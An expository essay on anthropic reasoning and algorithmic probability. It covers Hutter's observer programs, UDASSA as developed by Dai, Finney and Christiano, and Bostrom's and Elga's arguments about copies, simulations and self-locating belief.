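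She does not have to accept this. The pair built on E always gives the same output as the pair (q, s), so the odds between them stay at 2^(−400), and by Hutter's rule she discards E. Hutter finds E philosophically attractive because it is safer: any particular theory may fail tomorrow, while E contains the right universe as long as the world is computable. But to make a forecast she must attach a row to E, and the row may be wrong, so she loses that safety.

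The penalty for specifying the row is essential. Standish (2018), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, considers a mind inside a program that runs every program and concludes that "you cannot tell which computer program is you". Infinitely many programs share the mind's history and differ later, and Standish holds that we are made up of all of them, which is the plainest form of the ensemble view. Standish then defines the weight of a computation as the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p that ever runs it, including programs that run it only because they run every program.

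The problem with that definition is that a program that runs everything adds weight to every computation. If such a program has 300 bits, it contributes 2^(−300) to each one. A computation whose shortest program has 10,000 bits and another whose shortest program has 10,050 bits then get almost exactly the same weight, because 2^(−10,000) is negligible beside 2^(−300). Differences in length would stop mattering for anything much longer than 300 bits, and Anna would lose her reason to expect an orderly tomorrow. Under Hutter's rule, the observer program has to contain q, so the 50-bit difference still affects the weights.

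### Length weights from an equal count

Hutter also uses the table to derive the preference for short programs instead of assuming it. The argument assumes that the table of all computed universes is the real world and that one is equally likely to be in any row. To make "equally likely" precise, Hutter counts only programs of at most L bits and then lets L grow without limit. The proof treats the simple case in which an observer sees the entire universe, so s is not needed.

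A program works just as well with unread bits added after its end. With 20-bit programs, a program that needs only 10 bits therefore fills 2^10 = 1,024 rows, and one that needs 13 fills 2^7 = 128. An equal count of rows gives odds of eight to one, which are the odds from the universal prior. In general, if the shortest program that fits the past has l bits, about 2^(L−l) rows fit it. If the shortest program that fits both the past and a certain future has l′ bits, about 2^(L−l′) rows fit both. The probability of that future is the ratio,

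2^(L−l′) / 2^(L−l) = 2^(−(l′−l)),

and L drops out. Most rows belong to programs close to L bits long, so the count has no built-in liking for short programs. Short ones do well because so many long ones are copies of them with padding.

Hutter accepts that the result is approximate, because the gap between the shortest program and the sum can be large for a stream. In an infinite collection, the proportion of members of some kind depends on the order in which one counts them, and Hutter counts in order of length. Other reasonable ways of sampling by length give the same answer, but a list ordered on some other principle might not. An advantage over the self-sampling assumption is that nobody has to decide who belongs to the reference class, because the derivation samples from all places in all universes, with or without life.

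### All location and no world

A later proposal fixes E as the world, so there are no rival hypotheses about what exists. Yesterday, another country, another branch of a quantum measurement and a world with different laws are all places in one computation, and learning physics means learning where one is in it. On this view, an observation that seems to rule out a universe shows only that one is not in that universe.

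Does this change any prediction? Let t be an observer program that reads the table directly, and let M′(x) be the summed weight of all such programs whose output begins with x. A program t can ignore the table and run any ordinary program itself, at a cost of c₁ bits for the instruction to do so. An ordinary program can compute the table and then run t, at a cost of c₂ bits. Therefore

2^(−c₁) M(x) ≤ M′(x) ≤ 2^(c₂) M(x).

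Anna's total loss over a life of forecasts is −log2 of the weight of what she saw, so her loss under one scheme can exceed her loss under the other by at most c₁ or c₂ bits. A universal machine with the table as a free second input is itself a universal machine, so putting all the uncertainty into location amounts to changing machines and has the same consequences. The two schemes may give different forecasts early on, but no stream of observations can show that one of them is correct.

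The proposal's gain is in how one describes the world, and that gain is open to challenge. A critic may object that E is simple only by the standard of a universal machine, so calling it the simplest world assumes what it should prove. A defender can reply that infinite collections are often simpler than their members on any measure that does not penalise size. For example, the set of all whole numbers can be defined in a line, while most hundred-digit numbers take about a hundred digits to specify. This reply is fair, but it supports large collections in general rather than E in particular.

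Predictions do change if a place's weight depends on when the computation reaches it instead of on the length of its address. Schmidhuber's "speed prior", from his 2000 paper, gives everything that FAST cannot compute within time t a total probability proportional to 1/t. On this prior, the probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. True randomness would take too long to compute, so the apparent noise in radioactive decay must come from a short, fast generator, and decays in distant places might be correlated. Schmidhuber encouraged physicists to look for such patterns. Finding one would be striking evidence, but a failed search would prove little because nobody knows how long the search should take.

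Anna may also not know how far along she is in the output. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, calculates the probability of being in a given brain state when the position is unknown. One program outputs a sequence of brain states and a second outputs a position in the sequence, so together they pick out one state. A short fixed routine merges the two into a single program that outputs that state and halts, and another routine turns such a program back into a pair. The probability is therefore the total weight of all programs that output just that state, up to a constant factor.

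Leuenberger splits this weight into two factors, the weight of a world and the weight of a location within it. A simulated person and an unsimulated one in the same physical universe share the same world weight, so only their location weights can differ. If there were a thousand simulated people for every unsimulated one, but each simulated person took 10 more bits to locate, the two groups would have about equal weight.

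### Predictors inside the world they predict

So far Anna has only observed, but if she also acts, her choices may be evidence of where she is. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts with a universal prior but treats its actions as coming from outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. They study a variant that applies the universal prior to actions and perceptions together. Suppose one program has Anna take the train tomorrow and another has her stay at home. In the variant, taking the train rules out the second program, whereas AIXI would treat her choice as an input compatible with either environment.

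*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a fuller theory in which each hypothesis is a whole universe with the agent in it. The agent is uncertain about both its surroundings and itself. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The prior favours universes that contain similar agents, because one piece of code can serve for several of them, which makes the program shorter. The agent can therefore treat its own choice as a clue to what similar agents will do. The theory bears more on which universe an agent is in than on which of two identical agents it is, because the predictions already concern one particular agent's perceptions and actions.

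In a 2012 model by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world, and it has no privileged channel for its perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem that arises when an agent is part of its world, but that it assumes too little to be clearly useful as a theory of intelligence.

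## Weighting each moment of experience by its shortest description, 1998 to 2011

Hutter weights programs that each output the stream of a whole life. A decade earlier, contributors to an internet mailing list had worked out a theory that weights each moment of a life separately. It is called UDASSA, short for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. It gives Anna a probability of being one observer-moment rather than another, without first choosing a world.

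Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, started the "everything" mailing list in 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his announcement, he suggested Schmidhuber's 1997 paper as a starting point, and one of his opening questions was what a reasonable probability distribution would be for the universe one is in.

### From worlds to moments

Four candidate ways to weight moments of experience appeared within five months. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, describes two that start from each world's weight in the universal prior. One gives every moment in a world that world's full weight, and the other divides the weight equally among the world's moments. Suppose a world of weight 8 contains 2 moments and a world of weight 1 contains 100. With full weights, the moments in the two worlds total 16 and 100, so Anna is probably in the world with 100 moments. With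 divided weights, the totals are 8 and 1, so she is probably in the world with 2. Full weights resemble SIA, and divided weights resemble SSA.

Dai immediately rejected full weights because some very simple worlds only count through all the numbers, and their output encodes so many moments that these would outweigh all others. Shared weights fail when a world contains infinitely many moments, because its weight can't be divided equally among them.

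The other two candidates don't refer to worlds. One represents a moment of experience as a finite string of bits and gives it that string's weight in the universal prior. The other distributes the weight over the inputs that make a universal machine output such a string, which gives the same probabilities for what one is experiencing now. Dai noted that both are less sensitive to the definition of an observer. Anyone who divides a world's weight among its observers must first decide how many there are, including whether borderline cases count.

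UDASSA's defining step is to assign a measure to each moment of experience. Let x be a string that records one moment of Anna's experience. The measure of that moment is P(x), the summed weight of all programs that output exactly x and then halt. The sum doesn't refer to worlds, so a world matters only if a short program computes it in order to output x.

Weighting moments instead of streams also settles an earlier worry, because a moment is a finished output. By Levin's coding theorem, the shortest program for such an output x always contributes at least a fixed fraction of P(x).

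The first full proposal apparently dates from 21 January 1999, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. It came in a thread that had opened a week earlier with a puzzle. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) supposes that one computer runs an intelligent program while a second only copies the first one's state after every step. Two computers that both ran the program would contribute twice as much experience as one, and the puzzle is whether the copier contributes any.

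UDASSA seems to imply that a detailed copy of a brain state adds to the measure of that moment of experience, since a short program can read x, the string that describes the moment, out of the copy as easily as out of the original. Anna could then raise the measure of a moment by X-raying her brain in enough detail. Someone who thinks that experience requires a computation, and not just a record of its states, would need a further rule to exclude such readings.

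### Making a world and reading it

The fullest early account comes from Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list. Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, credits Dai with dividing a program, as Hutter later did, into n bits that create a universe and m bits, the pointer, that read x out of it. The pair contributes

2^(−(n+m))

to the measure of x. Hutter's pairs output a whole life, and his rule selects the shortest pair. Here one adds up the contributions of all pairs.

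The pointer must specify the place and time of Anna's brain and the layout of her neurons. It must also include a way to recognise a neuron firing in data at the smallest scale of physics, where a single neuron is as large as a galaxy is to us. Finney estimated that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized piece of space and that the whole pointer might take less than 1,000. The first figure is consistent with a simple calculation. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and a brain takes up about a litre, so there are some 4 × 10^83 possible places, and specifying one takes about 278 bits. The second figure looks too low, since 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes of code. But the argument would still work with a much longer pointer, because Finney guessed that x itself runs to gigabytes at least, and one gigabyte is 8 billion bits.

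Counting the pointer's length gives almost no weight to many trivial sources of experience. As with Hutter's list of binary numbers, a program that merely counts adds almost nothing, because its pointer would have to contain all of x. Finney applied this to a vat of water in a reply to Dai on 30 January 1999. Billions of molecules collide in every neuron-sized region of the vat, so one can always select a few collisions that match the firing of Anna's neurons. Making the selection takes something like a full simulation of her brain, so the vat adds almost nothing to her measure. The question becomes how much the vat contributes to a given mind, rather than whether it is conscious.

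Finney questioned why a pattern buried in noise should count for less than the same pattern out in the open. The best answer Finney found was that anyone who already gives shorter programs more weight has no special reason not to weight patterns in their output the same way. This is consistent, but it justifies the penalty for a long pointer only to people who already accept the penalty for a long program.

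*UDASSA*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, describes a harder case invented by the computer scientist Andy Drucker. Someone encrypts a simulation of Anna's brain so that it can run without ever being decrypted, and puts the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. A pointer can fetch the key and read the mind, but it needs a second address because the key is so far away. If each address takes 300 bits, the second divides Anna's measure by 2^300. Even if the key is destroyed, the pointer can take it from an earlier time, which is impossible with the vat of water because it never had a key.

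### Copies, tables and the number 3

Finney's formula counts every universe that contains x. Some differ from ours only in a distant galaxy, or in the result of a coin toss that Anna has not looked at yet, and in others she is in a simulation. Finney took the ensemble view, writing "We are living in all of them", but the formula is equally consistent with the view that we live in a single unknown program.

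The theory takes its name from Finney's post *UD + ASSA* (2005), which later became the web page *Summary of UDASSA*. The universal distribution (UD) supplies the measure. The absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA) is that Anna should regard her present moment as randomly selected from all moments, and this theory weights the selection by the measure.

The *Summary* adds that "copies count", even exact ones. Finney imagines infinitely many machines running all possible programs, and defines a thing's measure as the fraction of machines that output it. A second Anna in the same universe adds to the measure of x because the pointer to her is a different address, so a second program outputs x. Finney's picture does not quite show this. If both addresses have 300 bits, the contribution doubles, and 1,024 such copies contribute as much as one copy whose program is ten bits shorter.

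If the pointer to an observer uses coordinates, adding another observer doesn't lengthen anyone else's description, because the new observer's location already had an address when it was empty. If the pointer instead lists all N observers and then picks one, each observer's description needs about log2 N bits in addition to those needed to make the list. Each new observer therefore slightly lengthens everyone else's description and lowers their weight.

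In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) also uses the theory to predict that physics fits in a short program and that the universe is not much bigger than it must be for humans to exist. There should also not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive today. The prediction about size is hard to reconcile with the existence of some 10²² stars, unless simple laws can't produce a planet like ours with fewer.

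Dai had already doubted that the theory could support such predictions. In a reply of 28 January 1999, Dai wrote that the premise of random selection yields no new conclusions, because Anna already knows who she is. The premise can only explain why she is not something stranger. This criticism does not apply to Anna's odds on the kind of world she is in. Those odds are the shares that different programs have in P(x), which are fixed once x is given. But to predict the number of aliens, she must compare her own measure with that of other minds, which requires deciding which strings count as minds.

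Finney wrote that "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and immediately observed that this seems to allow being a table or the number 3, which has a far shorter description than any person. Finney proposed comparing ourselves only to objects of similar nature and complexity. But those objects form a reference class, and many people had hoped that using description lengths would avoid the need for one.

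### The rediscovery and infinite space

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, arrived at the theory independently. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, takes up the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists. Christiano suggested applying the simplicity prior directly to experiences, whereas writers usually use simplicity to pick a universe and then count the observers inside it by some other rule. Dai replied that this had been his own main approach until he gave it up for updateless decision theory, and Christiano added a note saying the idea was exactly Dai's. Nine days later, Christiano applied the idea in detail to infinite space, a splitting computer and quantum probabilities.

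An infinite universe doesn't have to contain infinitely many people whose experience matches Anna's, but it will if matter is arranged at random in region after region. Anna then can't give all of these people the same probability of being her. Dai concluded in an April 1999 message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the hypothesis of equal chances is inconsistent, not that such a universe is impossible.

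An earlier message from Dai to Bostrom shows how unequal shares behave. World A contains infinitely many people and world B contains one, and they start at even odds. Suppose the people in A have a total measure of 0.5, while the first person in A and the only person in B have 0.005 each. On finding that she exists, Anna raises her credence in A to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 100/101.

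If she then learns that she is the first person in her world, her credence falls back to 1/2. If everyone had equal measure, she would have been certain of A just from knowing that she exists.

UDASSA supplies unequal shares because a remote position takes many bits to specify. In Christiano's example, a moment occurs at a step whose number has 56 digits, which takes about 185 bits to write down. More generally, a program can write a large whole number k, in a form that marks where the number ends, in about log2 k + 2 log2 log2 k bits. Position k then has a weight of about

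1 / (k (log2 k)²),

and these weights have a finite sum. The bits that mark the end of the number are essential, because the sum of 1/k alone is infinite.

The total weight of all moments is finite in any universe, since the weights of all halting programs add up to at most 1. How that weight divides among the moments is less certain, because it depends on where the counting starts, and a universe that looks the same everywhere has no obvious starting point. Christiano objects to instead choosing an arbitrary large region and counting equally within it. Weights that fall gradually from an arbitrary origin are smoother, but this method seems no less arbitrary. The best argument for it is that moving to another origin that takes 50 bits to describe changes no weight by more than a factor of about 2^50.

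The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains, which may outnumber ordinary brains without limit in a universe that lasts forever. If chance copies of x occupy a fraction ε of all places in the later ages, and the weights fall off smoothly, the copies together get about a fraction ε of the weight of those places, however many copies there are. For a brain state with gigabytes of detail, ε might be 2^(−8,000,000,000) or less. If the pointer to one ordinary Anna needs only a few thousand bits, she gets more weight than all the copies combined.

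The argument depends mostly on that last condition, which is plausible if the big bang is a starting point with a short description and ordinary brains appear fairly soon after it. In a universe with no beginning, ordinary brains would be as far from any origin as the chance ones, and the comparison would again depend on which kind is more common.

### A computer two atoms thick

Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of Anna, and someone slices it into two one-atom-thick computers that both continue it. Did the original computer already count as two?

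If the thick computer did not count as two before it was sliced, then slicing it created a second Anna. It is hard to say when, because the layers might have been able to run independently before anyone separated them, or they might synchronise from time to time after separation and destroy themselves if they disagree. If the thick computer did count as two, then some simulations count for more than others that run the same program, and we need a way to compare computers made of different materials.

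UDASSA implies that the simulation counted as two even before the slicing. A pointer can find it in the upper layer or in the lower one, and the two addresses have about the same length. If each takes 300 bits, the total weight is 2 × 2^(−300) both before and after the slicing, so no moment of transition is needed.

A drawback of this weighting is that a mind's measure depends on its size and speed. Finney had already noticed that big, slow minds would have more measure than small, fast ones, because it takes fewer bits to specify where and when they are. Shrinking a simulated brain to a thousandth of its volume adds about 10 bits to its address in space, and speeding it up a thousandfold adds about 10 bits to the address of each moment in time. Together, these changes would reduce each moment's measure to about a millionth of what it was. Finney tentatively accepted this and concluded that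 people who hope to move their minds into tiny, fast computers may be taking something like a large chance of dying.

Dai replied to Christiano by asking whether anyone would really accept such an equivalence. Suppose the owner of the thick computer lets Anna choose between moving to a thin one and tossing a coin to decide whether to shut the simulation down. Either option halves her expected measure, but most people would surely prefer to move. Another reader found it odd that two nearly identical addresses count for as much as two very different people.

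A later commenter challenged the arithmetic, arguing that a pointer is a program and need not be a plain coordinate. Suppose the thick computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads. If pointers are plain coordinates, heads destroys half of the addresses, so Anna should expect tails at odds of two to one. But a program could find the computer at an earlier time and then follow it. Losing a layer would barely change such a pointer, so it would barely change Anna's measure. If the computer splits, the pointer needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half of the measure.

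The conclusion about splitting therefore holds for both kinds of pointer. The conclusion about thickness depends on plain coordinates, though tracking does not remove the effect entirely, because the pointer must still specify the computer's location once, and that takes fewer bits for a thick computer. P(x) includes both kinds of pointer, and the shorter ones contribute most of its value. Nobody has worked out which kind is shorter, because that depends on how many bits it takes to define "the same computer" in terms of atoms.

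### Quantum probabilities

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. Finney thought this interpretation was the biggest problem for the theory that weights experiences by their shortest descriptions. Branches have been multiplying since the big bang, so an address that specifies one of them might need around 2^100 bits. x contains far fewer bits than that, so a program that simply stored x would be shorter. A many-worlds universe would then contribute almost nothing to the weight of anyone's experience.

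Finney considered two possible solutions and found neither attractive. The first was that most branches somehow contain the same people. The second was that there is only one history and a short program generates its apparent randomness, as under Schmidhuber's speed prior. Everything since before the big bang, including which sperm fertilized each egg, would then follow from one small number.

The estimate of 2^100 bits may be too high. Branches that differ only in events that have left no trace in Anna all contain x, so the pointer doesn't have to specify one of them. Christiano's version uses this. The pointer computes the quantum state at some time, samples a definite arrangement of matter from it using extra program bits as a random seed, and reads Anna's brain from the result. The measure of x is proportional to the number of seeds that lead to it. Only the chance events on which x depends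 now add to the description length. They include the accidents behind Anna's existence and much of what she remembers, and it is still unknown whether they come to fewer bits than x.

The pointer also needs a rule for sampling arrangements of matter. Quantum mechanics gives each arrangement a number called an amplitude, and by the Born rule, the chance of observing an arrangement is proportional to the square of its amplitude's size. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give chances of 36% and 64%, whereas a pointer that sampled in proportion to the amplitudes themselves would give 43% and 57%. Why do our observations match a pointer that samples by the squares?

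Christiano gives reasons to think that the squared rule is simpler. The sum of the squares stays the same as the state evolves, so a program has to scale them only once, whereas the unsquared sizes need rescaling at every moment and have an infinite sum in an infinite universe. A pointer that changed rules just before an experiment would be longer still, and Anna can dismiss it for the same reason that she dismisses a sudden change in the laws of physics. Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application*, appeals to a theorem that only the squared rule gives probabilities that don't depend on the basis, the set of alternatives in which one chooses to write the state. The theorem supports the squared rule but doesn't rule out other pointers, because a program can use extra bits to specify a preferred basis.

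None of this derives the Born rule from UDASSA. In the first post, Christiano treated the rule as a test that the theory might fail, and hoped that the number of ways to specify a moment would follow the squared amplitudes. The later argument, which is reasonable but more modest, is that we adopt the rule because it fits past observations, and that its success is no more mysterious than that of any law of physics.

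Another objection is that a preference for short descriptions conflicts with true randomness. The forum post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* considers what someone who has seen a million fair quantum coin tosses should expect from the next thousand. The Born rule gives every sequence the same chance, 2^(−1000), while the universal prior favours simple sequences. A program that copies a million random bits and then prints only heads might need just 30 bits more than one that copies random bits for ever. That would give a thousand heads a chance of about 2^(−30), far higher than under the Born rule. This is still only about one in a billion, and Christiano replied to a similar objection that ordinary prediction with the universal prior has the same feature. Hutter's bounds on the prior's total error support this, although they apply to streams and not to isolated moments.

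### The mind without the world

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that if shorter descriptions have more weight, it may seem that Anna should be a solipsist, believing only in her own mind. The commenter argued that a world together with a pointer determines her mental state, so it contains at least as much information as the mental state alone, which should therefore be the simpler hypothesis.

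Christiano's reply depends on what "simple" means. A description of x can be any program that produces it, including one that computes a universe and finds Anna in it. The commenter is right that, apart from a constant, the shortest description of x is never longer than that of the world with its pointer. But if the program that computes the world is the shortest, the two lengths are the same, and the shortest description of the bare state includes a description of the world. With Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits for the laws of physics and Finney's 1,000 for the pointer, that program takes 161,000 bits plus the bits needed to specify chance events, while storing one gigabyte of experience directly takes 8 billion bits.

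Christiano accepts that the approach is solipsistic in one sense, since it starts from a single subjective state. He calls this "an empty sort of solipsism" because other people's states have equally short descriptions.

The commenter came to understand the reply but did not find it conclusive. A pointer to x in a vast collection of branches could be as long as x itself, as it is for a program that merely counts. Some compressed descriptions of x might also go through a smaller universe unlike ours. It is unclear whether the mental state of Socrates, or of a cow, contains enough detail to make general relativity part of its shortest description. Christiano's answer requires x to be detailed enough, but one moment contains much less detail than a lifetime of observations. Because the theory weighs moments separately, it can use only what Anna remembers of that lifetime at each moment.

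### Landmarks and machines

An address can start from a landmark, so people who live near easily described things gain measure. The commenter gave the example of a supermassive black hole. Christiano conceded that the theory has many such artifacts, but doubted that black holes matter much, because defining one takes a fair number of bits. The effect would be real for a landmark with a very short description.

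The difference in measure between two people need not be small. Suppose Matolcsi's landmark, the coldest spot in the history of the universe, is in a laboratory on Earth. Someone who lives 10,000 kilometres from it has about 100 million times as many possible locations as someone who lives 1 kilometre away. Specifying the distant person's location may therefore take 27 more bits, which would give that person about a hundred-millionth of the neighbour's measure, unless another landmark is closer. Rice adds that a person's measure would rise and fall during an ordinary walk, although nobody feels more real in one part of a park than in another.

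In 1999, Dai answered worries of this sort by saying that one can't directly experience one's own measure. This removes the conflict with experience, but also a possible test. The neighbour and the distant person have the same kind of evidence about themselves, and the difference between them comes entirely from how a machine encodes positions.

The choice of machine matters more when measuring a single moment than in prediction, where later data can make up for a bad choice. Finney complained in a June 1999 message that one can "cook the books" by picking the machine. By 2005 Finney could only hope that one machine would someday stand out as the natural unit, and in 2011 Christiano knew of no good argument for any particular choice.

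Whichever machine is chosen, a universal prior gives zero weight to anything that no program can produce, such as a device that decides whether any given program will halt. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, considered a broader measure based on set theory and found that it too gave zero weight to a device that could settle every statement of set theory. If we give such devices zero probability rather than a very small one, no evidence could ever persuade us that we had found one.

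### No odds on what comes next

UDASSA assigns a weight to each moment of experience, but Anna would often rather know what will happen to her. When Christiano's account appeared, Dai pointed out that there is no good way to get from the weights to such a prediction.

Suppose someone copies Anna, and an hour later copies the copy, so that there are three of her. If the three final moments have equal measure, it seems that at the start she should have given a probability of 1/3 to ending up as the original. If she instead follows her path through the two copyings, the probability is 1/2, because she has a 1/2 chance of remaining the original at the first copying and the second doesn't involve the original. The theory assigns a measure to each of the three final moments, but it does not determine which of them continue her moment at the start, or in what proportion.

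Even the three measures depend on how the addresses work. If a pointer uses one bit for each copying, the original has the address 0 and the others have 10 and 11, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it uses spatial coordinates, the weights are equal. Rice finds the same dependence in notes on a related puzzle and leaves it unresolved.

Hutter's method does not have this gap, because it weights whole streams of observations. A program for Anna's stream must specify which body the stream follows after each copying, so its pointer includes the links between moments. M(xb)/M(x) then gives the odds on her next observation. Dai deliberately left these links out. In 1998 Dai wrote that probabilities for "I will observe X" are not testable predictions, since all anyone has is a present experience and its memories. In the exchange of January 1999, Dai called the forward flow of consciousness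 an illusion and preferred, at least intellectually, the view that each moment simply is what it is.

Christiano had hoped to combine the weights with people's preferences about uncertain futures, such as an even chance of being the original or the copy, to choose between worlds that contain many versions of himself. Dai objected that our preferences concern future experiences, and UDASSA gives no probabilities for those. Under the pure form of the theory, Anna would have to choose by the weights of moments alone, and there would be no fact about which of them will be hers.

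## Counting every copy equally, 2002 to 2026

UDASSA can give two people with identical experiences different weights because one of them is harder to locate. The size of the difference depends on which universal machine someone chooses. Most philosophers who wrote about copies instead treated each copy of a person as a separate candidate for being that person and gave all the candidates equal weight. This approach requires no universal machine or addresses, but it does require deciding what counts as a copy.

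### Evidence in a world where everything is observed

*Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) begins with a problem in testing cosmological theories. A black hole emits particles at random, so it has a tiny chance of emitting a human brain in any given state. If the universe contains infinitely many black holes, every possible human experience occurs in some brain.

Suppose one theory predicts that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the measured value, and a rival predicts 3.1. If the universe is infinite, somebody is certain to observe 2.7 under either theory. Learning that somebody observes 2.7 therefore doesn't change the odds between the theories, and the same is true of any other observation. Counting only genuine observations doesn't help, because chance also produces patches of space at the wrong temperature with real instruments in them.

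Bostrom's solution is to treat the evidence as the fact that *we* observe 2.7, and to apply SSA with all observers as the reference class. If the first theory is true, nearly everyone who measures the radiation gets 2.7. If the second is true, only a few observers do, by chance, so the measurement strongly favours the first theory. This reasoning doesn't require believing that souls were randomly assigned to bodies, because the probabilities only express what we should believe.

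A smaller case shows the arithmetic. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on tails it is the other way round. A man who sees a black beard in his mirror should give heads a probability of

(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

SIA gives the same answer because there are three people either way. Bostrom assumes a finite number of observers, so the method does not yet cover the infinite universe that raised the problem.

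### The simulation argument

In 2003, Bostrom applied similar counting to people inside computers. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations like ours survive long enough to be able to simulate their own ancestors in full detail. Let N be the average number of such simulations that each survivor runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. For each unsimulated history there are fN simulated ones, so the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

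fNH / (fNH + H) = fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand survives and the survivors run a million simulations each on average, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and 1,000/1,001 of all people, or 99.9%, are simulated. This calculation assumes that simulated histories contain as many people on average as unsimulated ones. That assumption fails if the civilisations that run simulations had unusually small populations, and Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction for this problem in 2011.

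N could be enormous. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. The fraction is then close to 1 unless f or N is close to zero. So at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Bostrom does not claim to know which. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, puts Bostrom's credence in the last possibility at roughly 1/3.

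The formula gives a fraction of people. Turning it into Anna's credence that she is simulated requires a rule that people who can't tell which member of a group they are should divide their belief equally among the members. Bostrom considered the rule fairly obvious, and a year later Adam Elga argued for it.

### Al, his duplicate and a coin

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil receives a message, which he knows is true, saying that the Philosophy Defense Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he should consider himself just as likely to be the duplicate as to be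 Dr. Evil.

The indifference principle behind equal counting gives equal credence to any two positions in the same possible world whose experiences feel exactly alike. Elga rejects as absurd a stronger rule that drops the same-world condition. That rule would require even odds between Anna's ordinary life and the life of a brain in a vat in another possible world. The principle therefore does not settle how likely each of Anna's three programs is to be the one running if only one is. If all three are running in one world, it gives each copy a credence of 1/3, however long the programs are.

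Elga argues for the principle using the example of a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and his duplicate wake up with the same experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes.

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the toss.
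2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the duplication did not depend on the coin. "Tails and I am Al" is therefore nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al".
3. It should also still be 10% if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. "Tails and I am the duplicate" is therefore nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al".

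The second and third claims imply that the two tails possibilities are equally likely. Adding the first claim implies that the two heads possibilities are equally likely too. Al's credence must be 45% in each tails possibility and 5% in each heads possibility, which gives him an even chance of being the duplicate.

Elga defends the third claim by changing the story so that only one man wakes up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma; if tails, the reverse. The man who wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is the condition in the third claim. He has still learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be certain of heads and would be wrong in nine runs out of ten.

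A critic can reply that this is circular. Suppose Al is 90% confident of being Al when both men wake. His credence is then 9% in "heads and I am Al" and 9% in "tails and I am the duplicate". If he learned that one of these is true, he would give heads 50%. Elga seems able to rule this out only by assuming that Al should have treated the two men equally from the start.

The coma case supports Elga's principle without relying on a count of copies. If the researchers run it 1,000 times, exactly one man wakes each time, and the coin lands heads in about 100 runs. Someone who wakes and gives heads 50% is badly calibrated. The argument is weaker where it moves from that case to the one in which both men wake. Elga connects the two through a series of cases in which both men wake and one is then put into a coma, after five minutes in the first case, after thirty seconds in the next, and with no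 delay in the last. Someone who doubts Elga's principle could still hold that the number of people awake matters.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler rolling a fair die faces a risk because the chance of a six is known. Dr. Evil has no known chance of being one man or the other, so perhaps no exact credence is right. Emily Adlam later went further and denied that reason can fix such credences at all. Infinite worlds remain a separate problem because they rule out equal shares.

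Elga is uneasy that, on his view, the fate of the Earth could depend on whether Dr. Evil or the Force can make more brains. Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats beforehand, each with experiences matching his and each facing torture if it surrenders. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture if they refuse, and he could respond with millions.

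### One experience or two

Suppose two identical computers both run the program for Anna's life. If they produce only one experience between them, there is nothing to count twice. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that they produce two. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and there would seem to be no moral objection to making a million such copies.

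The opposite view would also undo the solution to the problem in cosmology. In a big enough world, every possible human experience occurs, whichever theory is true. If each experience counted only once, the experience of measuring 2.7 kelvin would be no more common under one theory than under the other.

*Quantity of experience* argues that a computer with unreliable parts, or one that only partly duplicates its work, can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. UDASSA leads to a similar conclusion by another route, since it assigns the two-atom-thick computer a measure rather than a count of copies.

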